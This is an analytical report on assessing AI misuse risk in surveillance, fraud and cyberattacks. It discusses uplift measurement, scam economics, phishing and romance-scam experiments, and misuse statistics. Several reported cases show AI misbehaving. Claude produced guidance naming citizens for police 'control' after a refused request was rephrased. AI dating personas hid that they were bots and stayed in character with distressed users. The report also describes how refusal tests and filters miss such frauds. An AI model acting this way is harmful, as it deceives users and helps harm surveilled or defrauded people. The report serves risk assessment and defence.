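Collected data has consequences for particular people when someone uses it to single them out. The Iranian unit used its collection of 155,216 tweets to pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. Its parent organisation, which had seven departments and offices across the provinces, claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

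Neither number measures uplift. Opposition figures often post under their own names to large audiences, so the unit may have already known most of the 39. The figure of 6,388 comes from the organisation itself and includes work done by people as well as by AI. To estimate what the model added, an assessor would need to know how many of the accounts were new to the unit and how long its officers would have taken to find them without it.

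In a Chinese case, selecting people led more directly to enforcement. A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused at first, but after the student rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for what the security services call "control". The measures included intercepting people on their way to file complaints, summoning them for questioning and watching their movements. In a related case, a local state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

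Other operators selected people for their weaknesses rather than their opinions. The operator recruiting informants in Syria had collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. According to Anthropic, Claude helped find people who were under financial stress, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The operator also noted which targets had relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Only someone able to call on China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

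Non-state groups do this too. The network that impersonated an activist, which is aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group, also scraped more than 500 social media channels. It sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, then used about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of them. If the Iranian authorities obtained those files, they would have a list of people in contact with a banned opposition movement.

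### When almost everyone is innocent

When the people sought are rare, even an accurate system can flag mostly the wrong people. Suppose a security service wants to find 100 people in a city of a million, and its system correctly classifies 99% of those 100 and 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the people sought, but also 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged is someone the service was looking for.

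Nearly everyone the system examines is innocent, so even a small error rate produces many more false flags than true ones. If the service were looking for 100,000 people in the same city, the system, with the same accuracy, would flag 99,000 of them and 9,000 innocent people, and 92% of the flags would be right. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing how common the targets are. To reduce the false flags in the original example to about 100, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 10,000 innocent people.

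The old remedy was to have people check the results. Checking the roughly 10,000 flagged people would take one analyst almost three years at half an hour each. This was a further protection, because a service that could not do this checking could not make much use of the flags. AI weakens this protection too, because a second automated check on everyone flagged would cost between $10,000 and $40,000, at $1 to $4 per profile. If that check were also 99% accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would leave 98 of the people sought and about 100 others.

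The two checks would probably read the same posts, however, so their errors may not be independent. A sarcastic joke about a bomb that misled one model could easily mislead the other. A second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as travel records, which is one reason joining databases adds so much to a surveillance system.

Lermen and colleagues calculated that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, one version of their system could find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. But they estimated its false-positive rate from only about 5,000 accounts that had no match. A single false match among those accounts would have pulled the calculated precision far below 90%, so the result depends on the system making no false matches at its strictest setting.

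No errors in 5,000 is impressive, but the true error rate could still be as high as about six in 10,000. At that upper limit, a search of 10,000 accounts containing one true match would name about six wrong people and have a 9% chance of naming the right one. Precision could therefore be anywhere from above 90% to below 2%. The experiments are convincing for cases where a stalker or police force already has good reason to think a match exists, but they do not yet support claims about searching an entire population for a handful of people.

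### Why an inaccurate system can still do harm

Mistakes in surveillance can harm people who are wrongly flagged, whereas a failed cyberattack usually does its intended victim little harm. If police questioned everyone flagged in the city of a million, they would reach 99 of the 100 people they wanted and about 10,000 who had done nothing. A government that cares little about those 10,000 people could consider this a success.

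Some governments would regard false positives as useful. People who know that a system reads their messages, but not how it decides whom to flag, have good reason to avoid certain subjects and friends. They would do so whether the system was 99% or 60% accurate, as long as the police actually visited people often enough. A state could therefore intimidate its critics without identifying the few who organise protests.

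Errors are also hard to discover. A false match between two accounts is a factual error, but no test can show that a post scored 7 out of 10 for "political sensitivity" should have scored 4. The people profiled rarely see their files, so they can't correct them. Officials may also assume that somebody has checked a guess if it comes with a confidence rating, like those in the S2T pilot.

Poor accuracy is therefore not a good reason for an assessor to rate a surveillance system as low risk, because an inaccurate system can be expected to cause a different and usually wider kind of harm. Improving accuracy does not necessarily make a system safe either, since one that identified dissidents without error would be very dangerous to them.

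### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Malian and Iranian cases are easy for most outsiders to condemn, but it is harder to say where lawful intelligence work ends and abuse begins in a democracy. In 2026, that question led to a public fight between an AI company and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

Anthropic already supplied models for the department's classified work. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in January the department asked to use them for "all lawful purposes". The company insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

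Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for a whole population. Congress and the courts wrote the rules when most purchased data took too much labour to read.

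The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, neither of which sells AI products, supported Anthropic in court. ACLU and CDT (2026) described the wide range of data that the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. Its supporters made a broader argument about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but said it could not build itself into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

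Parnell's reply does not settle whether all mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. If it is, Anthropic's exception would not have prevented anything the department was allowed to do. But if Amodei is right that agencies can legally buy and analyse data about Americans in bulk, then "all lawful purposes" includes what the exception was meant to stop, and the company had a sound reason to want the restriction in writing. The department also had a legitimate worry, because nobody had defined "mass" and a supplier might interpret it differently in the middle of an operation.

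According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February by ordering that Anthropic be designated a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

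The courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

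On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the restrictions on Claude and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers.

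On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The case is about how the government may treat a supplier, so it will not determine whether an agency may use AI to analyse data it has bought. The department can also get AI from other companies, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. A restriction in one company's contracts can delay a use or draw attention to it, but only legislation would bind every supplier.

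Anthropic's exception is also narrower than its rules for ordinary customers, because it covers only domestic surveillance. Amodei explicitly supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The exception would not protect a journalist in Berlin from profiling by an American agency, although the company treats similar profiling by Chinese agencies as misuse. There may be good reasons to trust one government more than another. An assessor who relies on that trust should say so in writing, and should ask, for every state, whether a court approves the targets, whether the data expires and whether people can challenge their files. Lakana 360, as its operator configured it, would fail the first two tests.

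### What to measure

No framework in METR's comparison sets a surveillance threshold, so an assessor has to choose both what to measure and what limits to set. These four measures are based on the labour that AI replaces and the mistakes it makes.

| Measure | What to record | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People covered per analyst | Accurate files that one analyst can keep up to date, with and without the model | Reports from real operations, with no controlled comparison |
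| Cost per profile | All costs, including human checking, divided by the number of correct profiles | $1 to $4 per attempt in one study, with a rough estimate of human time |
| Linking accuracy | Recall at a fixed precision, with the number of candidates | Tested on several sets of accounts, with up to 89,000 candidates |
| False-positive rate | Share of people with no true match whom the system names anyway | Tested on about 5,000 accounts |

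The number of people each analyst can cover is the most important of these because it directly measures the old limit, but none of these studies tested it. A trial could give trained investigators realistic posts and records for a large set of invented people, and let half the investigators use a model. Other investigators would then check the files for errors without knowing which group wrote them. The trial should last several weeks, since keeping a file current takes more work than writing it once. If the model let each analyst keep 1,000 accurate files instead of 50, a service with 20 analysts could watch 20,000 people instead of 1,000.

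Cost per profile should also be compared with what human investigators would charge. Lermen and colleagues measured what their system cost to run, but they did not pay investigators to attempt the same identifications. An assessor therefore knows that the system is cheap, but not how much cheaper it is than an investigator or whether an investigator would have made fewer mistakes.

None of the four measures would have caught the consultant in Mali, who needed help with engineering more than with analysis. Assessors should therefore add a test that gives a model requests for surveillance software that look like routine work. They should record how much of a simulated system the model completes and when it refuses.

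The false-positive rate is the easiest gap to close. To show with reasonable confidence that a system names the wrong person for fewer than one in 10,000 accounts that have no match, a tester needs to run it on about 30,000 such accounts and get no false matches. The test would cost $30,000 to $120,000 at Lermen and colleagues' prices.

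## Fraud at scale

Fraudsters, like security services, have to pick a few people out of a large population. Most people who receive a scam message will never pay, so time spent on them earns nothing. AI makes that wasted time much cheaper. How much more criminals can steal as a result depends on the steps AI does less well, above all getting the money out of victims' accounts and keeping it.

### What AI takes over and what it leaves to people

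| Kind of fraud | Work AI can take over | Work that still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation by cloned voice or video | Imitating a relative, boss or celebrity | Receiving the payment, and sometimes collecting it in person |
| Targeted phishing | Researching the recipient and writing the message | Turning stolen passwords into money |
| Long romance and investment scams | Weeks of conversation, in the victim's language | Live video calls and moving the money |
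| False identities | Profiles, job applications and even the job itself | Appearing at interviews and handling the pay |

Voice cloning lets criminals imitate a particular person's voice, which hardly any gang could do before. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes callers who imitate a loved one in distress, and criminals who imitate a chief executive to get an employee to wire money. But some of the largest individual losses still depend on couriers who collect gold or cash from victims in person. The FBI received about 725 complaints about these scams, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint.

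AI also helps phishers choose their targets. In 2025 Anthropic found a member of a Russian-language crime forum using Claude to sort data stolen from infected computers. Claude ranked the websites each victim visited and built a profile of the victim's habits, but someone still had to turn those profiles into money.

Romance and investment scams need the most conversation. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. Gressel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* and concluded that 87% of the labour is routine conversation that AI could readily take over. If AI did all of that work and the existing staff moved to the remaining 13%, the same operation could handle nearly eight times as many victims, though it would need proportionally more ways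 to receive money.

Using a false identity to get a job is a less obvious case, because AI can help with the work as well as the deception. Anthropic found North Koreans holding remote engineering jobs under false identities who seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write a professional message without Claude. Such workers used to need extensive training, so AI had removed a bottleneck. They still had to get through interviews, where the FBI says employers have noticed interviewees whose lip movements don't match their voice, or whose coughs can be heard but not seen.

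Nearly all these frauds need money mules, who receive stolen money and pass it on. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports investigations of more than 2,900 mules and scammers in six months. Cryptocurrency reduces the need for mules because transfers are irreversible and hard to trace. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Long investment scams, which benefit most from automating conversation, are therefore also among the frauds least limited by a lack of mules.

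### Why scammers want most people to ignore them

The best explanation of how automated conversation might affect fraud predates chatbots. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asked why so many scam emails tell absurd stories about stolen millions in Nigeria, a country that many people already associated with scams. He argued that the absurdity helps the scammer.

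Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but when someone replies, the scammer has to spend days or weeks writing back. A person who replies, becomes suspicious and drops out is a false positive, who has taken up the scammer's time and paid nothing. An absurd email attracts far fewer such people than a plausible one would, because it puts off nearly everybody except the most gullible, who are also the most likely to pay.

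The simplest version of the model gives the condition under which a scammer would profit from pursuing everyone:

share of people who would pay > C ÷ (G + C)

C is the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay, and G is the net gain from someone who does. If a conversation costs $20 and a victim yields a net $1,980, the scammer needs at least 1% of people to pay to break even. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to 20 cents, about one in 10,000 is enough. Herley guessed that at most one person in 10,000 would fall for the Nigerian story.

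Scammers can rank people by how likely they seem to pay and pursue only the most likely. In Herley's main example, a scammer shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't correctly picks the one who would 90% of the time. If 10,000 people in a city of a million would pay, and each yields nine times the cost of a conversation, the formulas give the most profitable number of people to pursue before and after AI cuts that cost to a tenth.

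| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People pursued | About 16,000 | About 175,000 |
| People who pay | About 3,400 | About 8,000 |
| Success per conversation | 21% | 5% |

The number of victims more than doubles, while the number of people drawn into a conversation rises elevenfold. Most of the additional respondents are people the absurd email was meant to put off, so the scammer now has a reason to write a plausible one. The success rate falls by three-quarters even though the fraud does more harm, so an assessor who saw only that rate would wrongly conclude that the scammer was becoming less effective.

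Cheaper conversations also make it less risky to start scamming. Herley describes a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt when one person in 1,000 would pay. The money covers 500 attempts, which leaves about a 60% chance of finding no victim. At 20 cents each, it covers 50,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim is practically zero.

Beginners in the model also have to find many victims before they can learn to recognise good targets, but they can't afford the search until they have learned this. Herley thought an accurate method might need hundreds of examples. A scammer who can afford to talk to everyone can collect them from those conversations.

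One defence Herley suggested was to give scammers more false positives, as hobbyists already do when they feign interest to waste a scammer's time. This would be much less effective against automated scams. A person typing each reply loses a lot of time to false positives, but a machine can reply to thousands of them at once for very little money.

There is little evidence for the original explanation. Herley found that 51% of the scam emails on one website mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned elsewhere in West Africa, but he had no data on which emails made money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that unsuccessful beginners may be copying a familiar format. This is a fair objection to his reading of the emails, but the arithmetic about cost holds whether or not scammers mention Nigeria deliberately.

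There are better reasons to doubt that AI would increase fraud as much as the table suggests. Herley counts someone as a potential victim only if the scammer can extract the money, so a shortage of mules could keep that number far below 8,000. Conversations would also be cheap for other scammers, and as they all approached the same people, some victims would run out of money and others would learn to recognise the story, leaving fewer for each gang.

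### What happens when researchers try it

The click rates that Jackson and colleagues used in their work on risk thresholds come from a 2024 experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The researchers divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for personalised emails written by human experts, 54% for personalised emails written by AI alone, and 56% for those written by AI with a person checking its work. The AI also researched each recipient, and its findings were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

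With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind the 54% result could be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. The experiment is good evidence that personalised messages beat ordinary ones, but it can't show that AI equals human experts, because it could have missed a gap of 20 points in either direction. Its most important result for Herley's model is that human checking added almost nothing, so a criminal could do without that labour. The models tested are now about two years old, so the results provide little evidence of what the best current models can do.

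Heiding and Lermen returned to the subject in 2025 with *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, which sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers. About 11% fell for them, though the true rate for such people could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. The rate was lower than in the first experiment, but the messages and recipients were different, so this doesn't show that older people are more careful. The result also doesn't measure uplift, because that would require a comparison with messages written by people.

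Older people lose more when a fraud succeeds. Americans aged 60 or over made 14% of the complaints that the FBI classed as AI-related in 2025, but reported 39% of the losses, about $112,000 per complaint. A criminal can make more money targeting people with large savings than targeting students, even if a smaller share of them fall for the fraud.

A romance scam can take months, much longer than getting someone to click on a link. To study longer deception, Gressel and colleagues had people exchange messages for a week with both human operators and an AI agent, without knowing which was which. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% who complied with the human operators'.

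This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can do the central work of a romance scam at least as well as people can. However, the human operators may have been less practised than scammers who work twelve hours a day under threat, and agreeing to a harmless request in a study is much easier than sending one's savings to a stranger. A week is also short for this kind of fraud.

*People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners mistake cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. When listeners were asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

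The experiment shows that the sound of a voice alone is poor protection, but it does not show how often a family or a finance department would be fooled. The success rate of real fraudulent calls could be lower than 80%, because a mother knows her son's voice far better than a test participant knows a stranger's, and she can ask him something or call him back. It could also be higher, because the participants had been told to listen for fakes and did not face a caller crying that he had been arrested.

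### A dating service staffed mostly by software

The best evidence on automated conversation in actual use comes from the Chinese studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on its dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 messages per person. At 30 seconds per message, the same traffic would have taken nearly 250 full-time workers.

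Anthropic found that the service also used real people, about one for every three AI personas, mixed into the same stream of profiles. These gig workers did what the personas could not, such as making live video calls and following users back on social media, so that a suspicious user would sometimes find proof that the service was real. Their typing was partly automated, with a smaller model offering three possible replies and the worker tapping one.

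The personas had instructions never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users were beginning to suspect a bot. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and bought more with in-app coins.

That way of charging avoids both problems in Herley's model. A romance scammer earns nothing from someone who chats for a month and then backs out, but the dating apps could earn money from that person all month, so the studio had less need to filter for the gullible. It also needed no mules, because its income looked like ordinary app revenue. Its weak point was app store review, so it disguised the links between its apps and could hide its outside payment page during review.

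A year earlier, Anthropic had described a Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers and advertised Claude as its model with high emotional intelligence. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, which counts the people using the tool and not their victims. Each user still had to carry on the conversation, whereas the personas in the dating apps did so unaided.

The case shows that AI can sustain deceptive conversation on a large scale. It is unclear how much harm resulted, because Anthropic gives no figure for what users spent and nobody has compared the apps with a similar service staffed by people. Some of the 25,000 users may have paid nothing, while others may have spent months attached to a fictional person.

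### How much people lose, and how much of it involves AI

Americans reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI classed 22,364 complaints as AI-related, about 2% of the total. These complaints reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
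| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI. This probably misses many cases, since victims who never suspected a chatbot won't mention one, and the FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The romance figure is especially hard to believe as a measure of AI use in romance scams, given what insiders told Gressel and colleagues.

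The same rule can also overcount. Someone cheated by a fake fund that claimed to trade using AI might well mention AI, even if people wrote every message. The 4% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum. Even a perfect count would not measure uplift without a baseline.

Phishing and spoofing losses reported to the FBI roughly tripled, from about $70 million in 2024 to $216 million in 2025, although the number of complaints fell slightly. Even if AI caused all $10 million of the losses labelled as AI-related, it would account for only about 7% of that increase. Either something else drove the rise or most victims could not tell that AI was used, and the FBI's figures can't show which.

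Losses in Singapore have been falling. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* puts them at S$913 million for the year, down 17.9%. In the first half of 2026 they fell another 17.9% from a year earlier, to S$410.6 million. The police credit measures such as orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation, and their own disruption of 47,500 phone lines and 52,200 websites. But losses from business email compromise almost tripled, to S$57.3 million.

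Australia's losses rose by 7.8% in 2025 to A$2.18 billion, according to the ACCC, the country's consumer regulator, but were still about 30% below their peak. Criminals could use much the same AI against all three countries, so the different trends suggest that defences, reporting habits and the choice of targets affect losses enough to hide any effect of AI. A rise or fall in one country's losses therefore can't prove whether AI has given criminals any uplift.

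Commercial estimates often fail to account for this difficulty. A blog post by a company called Reverse Australia is headlined *AI Voice-Clone Scams Drive $2.18B in Australian Losses for 2025*, but that figure is the official total for all scams, including those that didn't involve AI. By comparison, Americans told the FBI they had lost a little over $5 million to calls and messages from supposed loved ones in distress, the scam most closely associated with voice cloning. That figure is surely too low, but it at least measures losses to the relevant kind of scam.

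Industry bodies can be vague too. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* links more than half a billion pounds of British losses to AI, citing UK Finance, which represents banks. UK Finance's claim that AI has lowered the barrier to entry is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI. Before using an estimate like this, or one from a company that sells fraud detection, an assessor should find out what made a case count as AI fraud.

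### Why a model can pass a refusal test and still run a scam

Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses plainly harmful requests, such as a request for an email that impersonates a bank. A model that refused every such request would get a perfect score but could still have played every persona in the dating apps.

The fraud in those apps could not be seen from the conversation alone. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes stayed in character even when a user disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

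Filters that scan the conversation have the same problem. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam dialogues through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. Early messages in such a scam are about work, pets and loneliness, and when money comes up, the victim may be the one who asks how to invest.

Training the model to refuse more often would not solve this, because a model that rejected every affectionate role-play or every bank message would also fail honest users and banks. Refusal scores are still useful for assessing misuse by careless criminals, but they measure how a model responds to suspicious requests, and many frauds can be carried out without making one.

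Proposed improvements to these evaluations would measure the results of a fraud instead. One such result is success against realistic victims, which the phishing and romance experiments already approximate. However, volunteers know they are in a study, and no ethics committee would let researchers take their savings. These tests can therefore show that a model gets people to click or comply, but they have to stop before the payment.

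Cost per victim reflects the economics better because it includes the time spent on everyone who didn't pay, which is where the most important saving occurs in Herley's model. But it can understate the change. In the city of a million, if AI cut the cost of a conversation from $20 to $2, the cost per victim would fall only from about $96 to $44, because the scammer would start pursuing less promising people. An assessor would therefore need the number of victims as well.

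A third suggestion is to record how long a model can keep a conversation going without human help, since a scam that needs a person every ten messages can't grow as fast as one that needs a person once a week. The reason a person has to step in also matters. The dating apps' personas could chat indefinitely, but the apps had to pass any user who insisted on a video call to a gig worker. Better live video could remove that limit without any improvement in the conversation.

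The last suggestion, losses after banks' checks, is closest to actual harm. Suppose AI doubles the amount that victims in a country try to send to criminals, from £10 million to £20 million, while banks go from stopping half of it to stopping 80%. Losses fall from £5 million to £4 million, even though scammers have become twice as persuasive. Something like this may be happening in Singapore, where police and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million of losses in six months by intervening while people were being scammed.

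Such checks work less well when the victim wants the payment to go through. In 80.8% of Singapore's reported scams, victims made the transfer themselves. In Britain, Payment Expert (2026) reports that losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, while losses from unauthorised payments, mostly card fraud, fell by 5% to £703.4 million. It also reports that the industry stopped 70p in every pound of attempted fraud, but its figures give 70p only for unauthorised payments, and about 57p when the transfers that victims made themselves are included.

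An evaluation also has to specify whose losses it counts. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that in the first year of Britain's reimbursement rules, victims got back 88% of the eligible money they had been tricked into sending. Reimbursement greatly reduces victims' losses, but it doesn't take the money back from the criminals.

No single company can easily measure all of this. A bank sees only the transfer, while the AI developer sees only the months of conversation before it. In the dating-app case, Anthropic could count the messages to within a few thousand, but the app stores and payment processors had the information about who had paid and how much.

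## Checking a threat model against reported misuse

As with fraud, no single organisation sees the whole of a break-in, an influence operation or a surveillance programme. An assessor who has built a threat model from tests and expert judgement can still compare it with reported misuse, but usually has to check one factor at a time. AI developers learn who is trying to misuse their models and how, companies that investigate break-ins learn which attempts worked, and police forces learn what victims lost.

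### Who reports misuse, and why

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers' threat reports | What people asked a model to do, often before any attack | Users of other models, users nobody caught, and most results | Showing that its models are powerful and that it polices them |
| Government agencies | Incidents across many kinds of victim | Secret details, and victims who never call | Getting organisations to act; justifying budgets and powers |
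| Security companies | How intruders got in and what they did | Attacks that failed, and victims who aren't customers | Selling protection |
| Incident databases | The range of harms that became public | Unreported harms, and often the number of people affected | Getting others to use the database |
| Crime statistics | Complaints and reported losses | Unreported crime, and usually whether criminals used AI | Showing that policing works or needs more money |

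A publisher's interest in a report's findings suggests which claims to check first, though it doesn't make them wrong. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, using data from almost a hundred contributors, but Verizon also sells security services. In an essay in the report, three US Secret Service officials write that AI agents invent new tricks as well as scaling up old ones, but they give no figures. Verizon's own analysis of AI-assisted attacks suggests otherwise, since fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example of malware, and the median was 55 examples. However, Verizon could only count techniques already in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, so it would have missed a truly new one.

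Official summaries can also overstate AI's role in breaches. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's national cyber agency, links AI-assisted attacks to 31% of recent breaches. In Verizon's data, 31% is the share of breaches that began with an exploited software flaw, whether or not anyone used AI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has a wider view than most publishers because it combines what it learns from Google's Gemini models with evidence from the break-ins its Mandiant investigators handle. Google also sells AI and security services, so it has two commercial interests in the subject.

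According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies heavily on media reports and public submissions, which favours newsworthy cases. How prominent misuse appears also depends on which incidents researchers count. Malicious use makes up more than 22% of recorded harms in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), while *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) puts unreliable outputs and bias first among 133 incidents involving production systems.

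Incident records are more useful for finding omissions. In the *Catalog*'s comparison, malicious use made up 17% of the risks researchers listed and 4% of those developers listed. A threat model based on developers' expectations may therefore leave out kinds of misuse that have already happened.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of AI agent failures, warns that its counts do not estimate how common incidents are or how well controls work. It gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims there are. For 390 of the 487 records, the published sources give no information about how the controls performed. Incident counts are also hard to compare between countries. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, so a country with few recorded cases may have nowhere to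 report them.

### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, whereas developers' reports usually describe a handful of cases. The researchers chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account did, extracted the methods and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

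Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 84% sought help with evading defences and 67% with writing malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (moving between machines inside a victim's network). Four-fifths used Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points reflect the actor's intent, skill, evasion and links to known threats. Another 35 reflect how much the model could help with the requested harm and which interface the person used, and the last 30 reflect actual or potential impact. They added the parts instead of multiplying them, so that someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a high score. They acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

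The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, though they concede that better detection may have contributed. Verizon used an earlier version of the same data, covering 793 actors over 11 months, and reported that less than 1% had a high or critical rating. Unless Anthropic changed its ratings between the two analyses, nearly all the accounts in the "medium or higher" group scored only medium, so the increase is less alarming than it sounds.

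### Coordination or skill?

Guru and colleagues argue that coordination of AI agents, rather than skill, now distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. They support the claim about skill with figures. Claude graded each actor's skill from prompts and tool use, and the grades correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

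AI may have made skill less important, or Claude may have graded skill badly. A novice whose agent does expert work can leave very similar records to an expert who delegates everything, so the two are easy to confuse, and grading errors would weaken any correlation. The team also found that removing skill from the score hardly changed the ranking of accounts. This is limited evidence, because skill is only one of several inputs to a component worth 35 points, and removing it would probably have changed little in any case.

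The part about coordination is based mainly on one case, the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The campaign scored the full 100 points but used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. According to Guru and colleagues, it stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage after another. MITRE ATT&CK has no category for this, so none of the 13,873 observations measures it directly.

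The claim is plausible, and several operations that Anthropic described in September fit it. But the study doesn't compare accounts that coordinated agents with accounts that didn't. A fair test would grade all 832 accounts for coordination and compare the grades with a measure that isn't part of the risk score, such as the number of confirmed victims.

Lateral movement was the strongest marker the team measured. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from how the score is calculated, because it depends partly on how harmful the requested work is. For now, an assessor should add coordination to an actor's profile alongside skill.

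### What bans can't show

Bans can't be used to estimate how common misuse is, because these accounts include only those that Anthropic caught and that left enough detail. The case studies from September 2026 are even less representative, and Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse".

A random sample would solve part of this problem, though it would still omit the accounts Anthropic never caught. If Anthropic drew 200 accounts at random from all its cyber bans and 6.5% of them involved lateral movement, the true share among banned accounts would probably lie between about 3% and 10%.

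The shares also may not describe how attackers work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different models at different stages, so someone could write malware with Claude and break into a network with another model. One person may also hold many accounts, as the Bangladeshi fake-news producer did.

A developer seldom learns whether an attack worked. Verizon tried to find out by comparing Anthropic's data with its own breach records. Phishing made up 44% of the network break-in methods that people sought Claude's help with, but its share of actual break-ins had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. An assessor whose model predicts a large increase in successful phishing of companies should take this evidence seriously.

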